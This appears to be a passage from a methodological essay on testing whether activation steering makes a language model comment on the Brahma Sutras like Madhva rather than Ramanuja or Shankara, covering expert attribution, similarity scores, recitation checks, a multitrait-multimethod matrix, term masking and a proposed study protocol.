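The pair that divided the schools most was atman (the self) and Brahman. Passages from Shankara's school often asserted that the two are identical, while those from Ramanuja's and Madhva's schools mostly asserted that they are distinct. The latter two schools differed only in their reasons for this claim. Ramanuja's school argued from creation by an undifferentiated divine will, and Madhva's from differences of degree among liberated souls. Matching claims without their reasons can therefore distinguish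 Madhva from Shankara but not from Ramanuja.

Translation into English can also cause errors. A script that translates both atman and jiva, the individual living soul, as "soul" would attribute comments to the wrong school, because the schools' usual positions are reversed when these two terms are compared. Shankara's school asserted that they are distinct in 39 passages, while Madhva's asserted some form of identity in 8 and Ramanuja's in 12. This is consistent with Shankara's view that the jiva is how the self appears while it is embodied, and that its identity with Brahman holds once someone sees through the appearance.

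In Bose's embeddings, the schools differed less on Brahman than on any other concept, which contradicted the extraction. Small samples were not the reason, as the schools had between 19 and 1,173 passages each. He suggests embedding the extracted claims instead of the passages, but has not tried it.

The extraction may also be unreliable. The label "is a qualified aspect of" accounts for 12,893 of the 28,322 relations, about 45%, and Bose believes the model defaulted to it in uncertain cases. The label is close to Ramanuja's doctrine, in which souls and the world qualify Brahman as its body. A steered comment that was hard for the extractor to label could therefore appear to support Ramanuja. For a few dozen comments, a scholar can extract the claims by hand instead.

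### Faithful readings that differ from the reference

Commentators choose what to mention, so a comment can be true to Madhva even if nothing like it appears in his commentary on that aphorism. *Retrieving Biblical Intertextual References in Karen Blixen's Seven Gothic Tales* (2026) tested how well models could find the Bible verses behind phrases in the Danish writer's stories, using a scholarly edition's commentary as the answer key. A literary scholar then re-examined 30 answers that had been counted as errors and judged 7 of them relevant. The 30 were not a random sample, so this result does not give an error rate for the key.

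Using several references helps. Metzger and colleagues treat the human translations of a passage as marking out a range of acceptable versions and ask how far outside it an output falls:

drift = distance from the output to the references' mean / average distance from the references to their mean

A drift of 1 means that the output is about as far from the centre as the human versions are. Four models produced 1,203 translations with a drift above 1.5, and a panel of three other models judged them without knowing which model had written each one. Each judge saw the Pali and all three references. The panel accepted 80% of the translations with a drift between 1.5 and 2 as legitimate variation. Major errors made up 8% of this group, 14% of those between 2 and 3, and 52% of those above 3.

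The rise comes almost entirely from Grok 4.3, which produced 82 of the 124 translations above 3. Three quarters of those 82 had major errors. For the other three models together, the rates calculated from the published figures are about 6%, 9% and 7% in the three groups, with no clear trend. Drift was useful for identifying a model that often left out text, but not much use for telling which of a careful model's unusual translations were wrong.

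One of the researchers, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 300 translations to check the panel. The panel identified 10 of the 15 major errors and never marked a valid translation as a major error, but it caught only about half of all errors. In the same sample, 19% of the translations with a drift below 1.5 contained an error, usually a minor one. Low similarity to the reference is therefore a reason to read a comment rather than reject it, and a sample of the high-similarity comments still needs to be read.

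For Madhva, the reference commentaries should come from his own school. His commentary, Jaya-tirtha's and those of other followers would show the range of Dvaita readings. Commentaries by Madhva, Ramanuja and Shankara together would cover Vedanta more generally, and a comment could fall in the middle of that range without belonging to any of their schools.

### A commentary the model has memorised

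Thibaut's translations date from 1890 to 1904, are out of copyright and are easy to find online, so they are probably in a language model's training data. Subba Rau's translation of Madhva may be too. If steering makes the model reproduce a passage from one of these translations, its comment will match the reference almost perfectly on every measure.

No published test of steering seems to have measured how often a model recites commentary from its training data. The nearest evidence comes from *Vectorizing Classical Tamil* (Gopinath and Sivanesan, 2026), which trained small models on 1,262 pairs of Tamil verses and commentaries. The paper examines five comments that one model wrote on unseen verses. Four began with the same phrase, and the comments contained long exact phrases from the training data, often from commentary on unrelated verses. A model trained on so little text has few alternatives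 to copying, so this is weak evidence of how often a large model would recite.

Recitation is fine for a reader who wants to know what Madhva wrote, but it doesn't show that the model can apply his views to a new question. The experimenter can search each comment for long runs of words that match the reference, remove them and compute the score again. The experimenter can also give the unsteered model the first line of Madhva's commentary on an aphorism and ask it to continue. If it can, that aphorism belongs in a separate group. The surest protection is a reference the model cannot have seen, such as a new comment by a Dvaita scholar, kept offline until the test is over.

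### The translator's voice

Scalena and colleagues' classifiers show how much of a translator's style remains in a text. If a steered comment picked up the phrasing of Madhva's translator, Subba Rau, it would move closer to "Madhva" and further from both rivals. Its relative score would rise, because subtraction removes only what the target shares with its rivals, which does not include Subba Rau's English.

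One remedy is to rewrite both the references and the steered comments in the same plain modern English. A language model can do this if the prompt never mentions a school and a scholar checks a sample for lost or altered claims. If the relative score holds after rewriting, the translator was not the main cause. Where a second English translation of Madhva exists, it allows a similar check, since changing the translator should leave the score roughly the same.

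### Length and register

Madhva's passages are much shorter than Shankara's, which also affects similarity scores. A long output scores higher on ROUGE because it covers more of the reference, and a short one scores lower on BLEU. An embedding of a long passage mixes several subjects, so a 100-word comment may match Madhva's commentary better just because both make one point. Scoring each comment against excerpts of about its own length, and keeping the best match for each commentator, reduces the problem. Each commentator should then have the same number of excerpts, because more excerpts give more chances of a good match.

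Gopinath and Sivanesan's controls show how much such surface features can raise a score. They trained a classifier to tell a verse's real commentary from a mismatched one. It was right about 84% of the time when all their sources were pooled, but between 50% and 60% of the time within a single source. Guessing would give 50%. In the pooled test, a mismatched commentary often came from another work, so the classifier could identify it from differences in vocabulary, length and register alone.

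They also scored comments by word overlap with the real commentary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Text compared with the real commentary | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Random commentary from the same work | 0.058 |
| The trained model's comment | 0.060 |
| The 25 most common commentary words, always the same | 0.108 |
| The best match anywhere in the training data | 0.195 |

A fixed list of common words scored better than the model. The model's comments were also no closer to the right commentary than a random passage from the same work, which suggests that the model had learned the style of commentaries but not the content of this one.

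The same control suits Madhva well. The experimenter compares each steered comment with his commentary on the right aphorism and with his commentary on, say, twenty others:

passage score = sim(x, Madhva on this aphorism) − average sim(x, Madhva on other aphorisms)

A comment that recites the supremacy of Vishnu under every aphorism may have a good relative score, because neither rival writes quite like that, but its passage score will be near zero. The passage score cannot replace the relative score, though, because a comment by any commentator can earn a good passage score if it discusses the right aphorism.

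## Using the three measures on the same outputs

An experimenter who has expert ratings, word scores and similarity scores for the same comments can check whether the three measures agree. But agreement supports the steering claim only if the comments' perspective causes it. Scores can rise and fall together because some comments are longer than others or contain more Sanskrit. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed a matrix to separate these causes.

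In their examples, the traits are characteristics such as honesty, and the methods are procedures such as ratings by classmates. In the Vedanta experiment, the three schools are the traits and the three measures are the methods, so every comment gets nine scores. The matrix shows the correlation between each pair of scores.

### A matrix for three schools

Suppose the matrix covers 72 comments, 24 steered toward each commentator. The experts rate every comment from 0 to 10 for each school separately. If they instead picked one school per comment, a vote for one school would rule out a vote for the other two, and the correlations between the three schools' scores would average about −0.5 regardless of the comments' content. The experimenter also subtracts each aphorism's average from its comments' scores, so that an aphorism on a devotional subject doesn't raise all the scores at once.

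In the table below (the numbers are invented), E is the experts' rating, W the word score and C the similarity to the reference commentary. The second letter is the school (M for Madhva, R for Ramanuja, S for Shankara). Bold marks the correlations between different measures of the same school. The numbers in brackets show how consistent each measure is, for instance between two halves of the panel or of the word list.

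| | E-M | E-R | E-S | W-M | W-R | W-S | C-M | C-R | C-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-M | (0.85) | | | | | | | | |
| E-R | 0.23 | (0.82) | | | | | | | |
| E-S | −0.09 | 0.10 | (0.88) | | | | | | |
| W-M | **0.38** | 0.14 | −0.07 | (0.90) | | | | | |
| W-R | 0.11 | **0.36** | 0.05 | 0.57 | (0.90) | | | | |
| W-S | −0.08 | 0.04 | **0.46** | 0.44 | 0.52 | (0.91) | | | |
| C-M | **0.46** | 0.16 | −0.10 | **0.50** | 0.30 | 0.16 | (0.93) | | |
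| C-R | 0.13 | **0.42** | 0.05 | 0.31 | **0.49** | 0.24 | 0.47 | (0.92) | |
| C-S | −0.09 | 0.06 | **0.54** | 0.14 | 0.23 | **0.54** | 0.29 | 0.40 | (0.94) |

Campbell and Fiske give four criteria for such a table. The bold values should be clearly above zero, and here they run from 0.36 to 0.54. They should also be higher than the correlations between different schools on different measures, which reach at most 0.31. The schools should relate to one another in the same way on every measure, and they do, with Madhva and Ramanuja always the closest pair and Madhva and Shankara always the furthest apart.

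The remaining criterion is that two measures of the same school should agree better than one measure's scores for two different schools. The experts' ratings meet it easily, and the similarity scores narrowly miss it in places. The word scores fail it, since those for Madhva and Ramanuja correlate at 0.57, while the word score for Madhva correlates with the experts' rating for Madhva at only 0.38. This is probably because a comment full of Vedanta terms matches all three lists and a plainly written one matches none, so the word score mostly measures how technical a comment sounds.

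The lists may still contain some information about the school. Subtracting the Ramanuja score from the Madhva score removes what the two share, and the experimenter can do the same with the experts' ratings. If all scores have the same spread, the correlation between the two differences follows from the table:

r = (0.38 + 0.36 − 0.11 − 0.14) / √[(2 − 2 × 0.23) × (2 − 2 × 0.57)] ≈ 0.43

The word lists help tell the two commentators apart, but the separate scores should not be reported as "Madhva" and "Ramanuja" scores.

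A lower bold value can be stronger evidence that two measures detect the same school if it exceeds the correlation across schools by a wider margin. For Madhva, words and similarity correlate at 0.50, but they also correlate at about 0.30 when one is scored for Madhva and the other for Ramanuja, probably because both respond to vocabulary. The margin is 0.20. Experts and words correlate at 0.38 for Madhva and at about 0.12 across the two schools, a wider margin of 0.26.

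A rule based on averages can miss that two perspectives are hard to tell apart. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) accepted a questionnaire scale as distinct if its correlation with another questionnaire's scale for the same trait was on average more than 0.40 higher than the related correlations between different traits. The experts and the similarity scores meet this threshold for Madhva, with an average margin of 0.435, but much of that margin comes from the comparison with Shankara. Against Ramanuja alone, the margin is 0.315, which is below the threshold.

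### How often real measures fail

Campbell and Fiske found that published tests rarely met all their criteria. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty, but at 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates were apparently rating how much they liked someone, or something equally general.

Model judges can show the same weakness. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used 1,700 machine-written summaries that three experts had rated for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. A GPT-4 judge's coherence scores correlated at 0.65 with the experts' coherence ratings, but at 0.75 with their fluency ratings and 0.75 with their relevance ratings. The experts mostly distinguished the qualities, although each expert's coherence and relevance ratings matched each other nearly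 as closely as different experts' coherence ratings did.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks with the same task structure or scoring format sometimes ranked the models more similarly than benchmarks for the same concept did. One widely reported measure of social bias ranked the models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

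Measures that pass may still agree because of a shared cause. In *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured six personality traits of prompted personas through a questionnaire, choices in imagined situations and free answers. In 63% to 75% of tests, depending on the dataset, scores for the same trait agreed across methods better than scores for different traits did. Zhang and colleagues warn that some of this agreement may reflect the style of the model that played all the personas. A model judge could likewise agree with the steered model because both make the same mistakes about Madhva.

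Noise lowers the bold values too. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.9 can't be expected to correlate above √(0.5 × 0.9), or 0.67, so an inconsistent panel will make a good word list look bad. The sample is also small. With 72 independent comments, a correlation of 0.38 would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.56, but comments on the same aphorism are not independent. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) offers formal tests of the criteria that correct for measurement error, but illustrates them with data from 18,047 people. With 24 aphorisms, it is more realistic to resample the aphorisms with replacement a few thousand times, keeping all the comments on each one, and recompute the matrix each time to see how often the word scores fail the criteria.

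### When the measures disagree

When two measures of a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest three explanations: neither measures the trait, one measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The last is plausible for a perspective, since a vector might convey Madhva's conclusions but not his way of reading an aphorism. The human commentaries help us choose among these explanations because we can use them to check whether each measure works at all.

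**If the word counts rise but the experts do no better than chance**, the vector has probably made Madhva's vocabulary more likely without changing the argument. Many wrong answers of "Ramanuja" suggest that the comments use devotional language the two schools share, while many of "none of these" suggest that the comments name themes but assert little. The next test is to steer again with the listed words blocked, as already described. If clear arguments then appear, the repeated words were probably crowding them out, and a lower steering strength may work better.

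Experts may attribute the comments correctly even though similarity to the reference commentary stays flat. The similarity measure may have missed a faithful comment, either because its wording differs from the reference or because the embedding is too coarse. Or the experts may have relied on a single clue, such as the name "Vishnu", which hardly affects the similarity of a whole passage. To find out which happened, a scholar who did not take part in the attribution can mark which of Madhva's claims each comment makes. If the claims are there, the similarity measure missed them. If they are not, the experts probably used a clue, and masking it should lower their accuracy.

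**Similarity may rise while the experts remain unsure.** If only raw similarity has risen, the gain may reflect just what all Vedanta commentaries share. If relative similarity has risen too, the most likely causes are the translator's English and memorised phrases, and rewriting the texts in plain English and removing copied phrases should remove most of the gain. If the gain survives, the comments may contain traces of Madhva's perspective too faint for the experts to identify. In that case, the experts' separate 0–10 ratings should lean slightly toward him even where their labels are split.

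Even agreement among all three measures calls for a check for recitation, because a comment copied from Madhva's commentary would satisfy them all.

### Masking the give-away terms

After a first round of blind attribution, the experimenter could test the experts again with the give-away words replaced by neutral ones. These would be the words that experts mentioned in their reasons and those with the highest scores on the word list. For example, "Vishnu", "Narayana" and "the highest Person" could all become "the Lord".

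Replacing words would be better than leaving gaps, because the number of gaps could become a clue. A replacement should also preserve the claim. Deleting "grace" from "release comes by the grace of Vishnu" removes Madhva's explanation of release, but "release comes by the Lord's help" keeps it. A scholar should approve each replacement using human-written texts, without seeing the steered outputs.

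The experts then judge comments that the experimenter generated with the first set but held back. Each comment has a masked and an unmasked version, and each expert sees only one of them. In this round they choose only between Madhva and Ramanuja, because masking would make "none of these" more tempting. Random guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time.

The useful figure is the share of above-chance accuracy that disappears:

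loss = (unmasked accuracy − masked accuracy) / (unmasked accuracy − 0.50)

| Texts (invented numbers) | Unmasked | Masked | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human commentaries | 90% | 80% | 25% |
| Vectors from recipe A | 75% | 70% | 20% |
| Vectors from recipe B | 75% | 50% | 100% |

The two recipes looked equally good before masking. With names masked, the score for recipe A's outputs drops about as much as the score for the human commentaries, which is acceptable because names are part of how the schools express themselves. The score for recipe B's outputs falls to chance, 50%. If the human commentaries had also fallen to 50%, the mask would have removed the doctrine, and the test could not be used to judge either recipe.

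High accuracy on the masked outputs doesn't prove that the experts recognised an argument, since they may have found a clue that nobody thought to mask. The reasons they give in the second round should show whether they now mention claims.

### A study with several measures

No published study appears to apply expert attribution, word or citation counts, and comparison with reference texts to the same set of steered outputs. Perhaps the nearest is *Activation Steering for Creative Estrangement*, a paper by Vechtomova, French and colleagues from the 2026 International Conference on Computational Creativity. They steered a small Llama model toward estrangement, the literary effect of making ordinary things seem strange, and modelled the effect on the films of Andrei Tarkovsky and David Lynch.

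A vector built from 60 pairs of plain and literary passages made stories more literary but hardly any stranger at strengths up to 6. Between strengths 7.5 and 8, estrangement rose from 2.5 to 3.5 on a five-point scale, but coherence fell from 3.8 to about 2.7. Adding a second vector, built from pairs of literary passages that differed in whether something impossible happened, produced moderately strange stories with less loss of coherence.

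Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o each scored the same 204 outputs on seven qualities. The rank correlations between their scores ranged from 0.68 for coherence to 0.94 for literary register, with 0.77 for estrangement. Because each correlation covers a single quality, it doesn't show whether one evaluator's estrangement scores follow its own originality scores more closely than they follow the other evaluator's estrangement scores. A full correlation matrix would show this. There is some evidence that the qualities are distinct, because the two sides of the second vector's training pairs scored almost the same on register and imagery but 4.12 and 1.88 on estrangement.

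The evaluator's written reasons showed two kinds of disruption that its scores did not separate. Stories from prompts asking for fragmented prose scored 3.78 on disrupted syntax, against 2.44 for stories steered with both vectors. On their own, these scores suggest only a difference in degree. Vechtomova and colleagues pooled the evaluator's one-sentence reasons for each group, removed the labels and gave them to another model, Claude Opus 4.6. It found that the prompted stories broke up punctuation and sentences, while the steered stories had intact sentences that contradicted one another.

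Six people (two artists and four computer science students) each read 16 stories without knowing how they were produced. Their average strangeness ratings ranked the four conditions in the same order as the automated estrangement scores did.

| Condition | Strangeness, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Two vectors | 3.75 |
| Prompted | 3.46 |
| One vector | 2.04 |
| Unsteered | 1.42 |

Like the model evaluator, the readers noted strange events in the steered stories and strange formatting in the prompted ones. The readers were more lenient on coherence, giving every condition at least 4.25, although the evaluator had found that steering made the stories less coherent.

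In direct comparisons, readers chose the two-vector story as the stranger one 16 times out of 24. Random guessing would produce 16 or more such choices about 8% of the time even if the choices were independent, which they were not. The agreement between the readers' descriptions and the evaluator's reasons is stronger evidence than this count, though six readers is a very small sample.

Nobody in the study had to attribute a steered story to Tarkovsky or Lynch. The closest test used the five sets of training passages, each with its own kind of estrangement. GPT-4o identified three sets correctly and confused the two based on Lynch. A judge of Vedanta might similarly separate Shankara from the others but confuse Madhva with Ramanuja. For steering toward a school, the most useful lesson is to keep the judges' reasons, because two comments could both average 6 out of 10 for Madhva, one for praising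 Vishnu and the other for arguing that the soul's bondage is real.

### Questionnaires about worldview

Another possible check is to give the steered model a questionnaire. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, gave eight models two surveys from human psychology. One has 18 items on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, with scores from 5,171 people for comparison. The other has 42 questions, with 119 positions to choose from in all, on subjects including free will, deity and what reality consists of.

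The researchers changed the models' answers with prompts and long dialogues. They did not use steering, but they name it as a possible next step. Telling a model that it was a philosopher did not change its answers to the 18-item survey, but moved its answers to the longer survey toward the view that reality is spiritual. A 171-word prompt on mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care moved more than half of the positions on the longer survey. The largest effects included more agreement that nature is conscious and that truth is relative, which is consistent with the prompt's outlook.

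A general survey would not distinguish Madhva well from Ramanuja, since the two would give the same answer to most questions about God and the reality of the world. A scholar could instead write twenty questions on which they disagree, such as whether liberated souls differ in their degree of bliss. The experimenter would ask each question with the vector on and off, shuffle the options and their labels, and also ask for a free answer. Shuffling is needed because Gao and colleagues found that vectors can make a model choose an answer by its label rather than its meaning. The unsteered baseline is needed because Lopez-Sola and colleagues' models agreed with one another on about half of the positions without any prompt.

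Such answers are only a supplement, because a model's stated views may not match what it writes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports this problem in its title. However, Zhang and colleagues found that personas' questionnaire answers matched outside descriptions of the characters slightly better than their behaviour did, with average correlations of 0.62 for the answers and 0.57 and 0.52 for behaviour. If a steered model chooses Madhva's answers but its comments argue like Ramanuja, an editor should go by the comments.

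### A protocol for the Brahma Sutras

The proposed plan below puts these tests in order. It needs a panel of about six scholars, ideally two trained in each school, plus one who prepares materials and does not judge.

1. **Divide the aphorisms.** The preparing scholar picks 24 test aphorisms on which all three commentators differ and 12 others for setting the strength. The rest are for building the vectors. Neighbouring aphorisms on one topic stay in the same group.
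2. **Prepare the references.** For each test aphorism, the scholar lists each commentator's claims and reasons. All the commentaries go into the same plain modern English. The word lists come from texts that the vectors did not use, preferably by later followers of each school.
3. **Test the automatic measures.** The word and similarity scores have to separate human texts by the three schools. A measure that fails gets repaired or dropped now.
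4. **Build the vectors.** Each school's vector contrasts its commentary with the other two. Its strength is the highest at which lay raters find the comments on the 12 aphorisms about as coherent as unsteered ones. The Madhva score plays no part in this choice.
5. **Fix the criteria.** The experimenter publishes a dated copy of the thresholds and the analysis before generating any test comments.
6. **Generate the comments.** Every test aphorism gets two comments from each vector, one for each round. It also gets an unsteered comment, one from each of ten random vectors, one from a plain prompt for each school and one from a keyword prompt. The first output always counts.
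7. **Run the first expert round.** The panel reads 72 steered comments and, for 12 of the aphorisms, one unsteered, one random-vector and one Madhva-prompted comment and three human texts, which makes 144 in random order. Each scholar gives a label, three ratings and a reason. At three minutes each, this takes about seven hours, spread over several days.
8. **Run the masked round.** The panel reads the 48 reserved comments for Madhva and Ramanuja, with 24 new human texts on the other 12 aphorisms.
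9. **Score and compare.** The automatic measures and a model judge with the references score everything. The scholar checks every citation, and the experimenter fills in the matrix from the 72 steered comments. Only then does anyone match the experts' labels to the vectors.

The thresholds below are judgment calls, and another experimenter could reasonably choose different ones before starting.

| Requirement | Threshold |
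|---|---|
| Experts recognise human texts | At least 80% correct for Madhva and for Ramanuja |
| Steering adds something | Experts answer "Madhva" at least 20 percentage points more often than for unsteered and random-vector comments |
| The result is specific to Madhva | Experts answer "Madhva" at least 30 points more often under his vector than under Ramanuja's, with p below 0.05 across aphorisms |
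| Another measure agrees | The relative similarity score beats the unsteered one on at least 17 of 24 aphorisms, which chance would do about 3% of the time |
| The measures detect the school | Experts and similarity agree on Madhva by at least 0.20 more than they do across Madhva and Ramanuja |
| Recognition survives masking | Steered comments lose at most half of their above-chance accuracy, and so do human texts |
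| The prose holds together | Lay raters find contradictions in at most 10 percentage points more comments than without steering |

Citations have no pass mark, because a faithful comment may cite nothing. The experimenter only reports the results of the scholar's checks.

The dated plan should also state how to interpret each failure. If the experts cannot recognise the human texts, the experiment provides no evidence about the vector. If they recognise the steered comments before masking but not after, the results support only the claim that the vector produces recognisable Dvaita vocabulary. If only the similarity score fails, the conclusion should rest on the scholar's list of claims, provided the scholar marks the comments without knowing which vector produced them.
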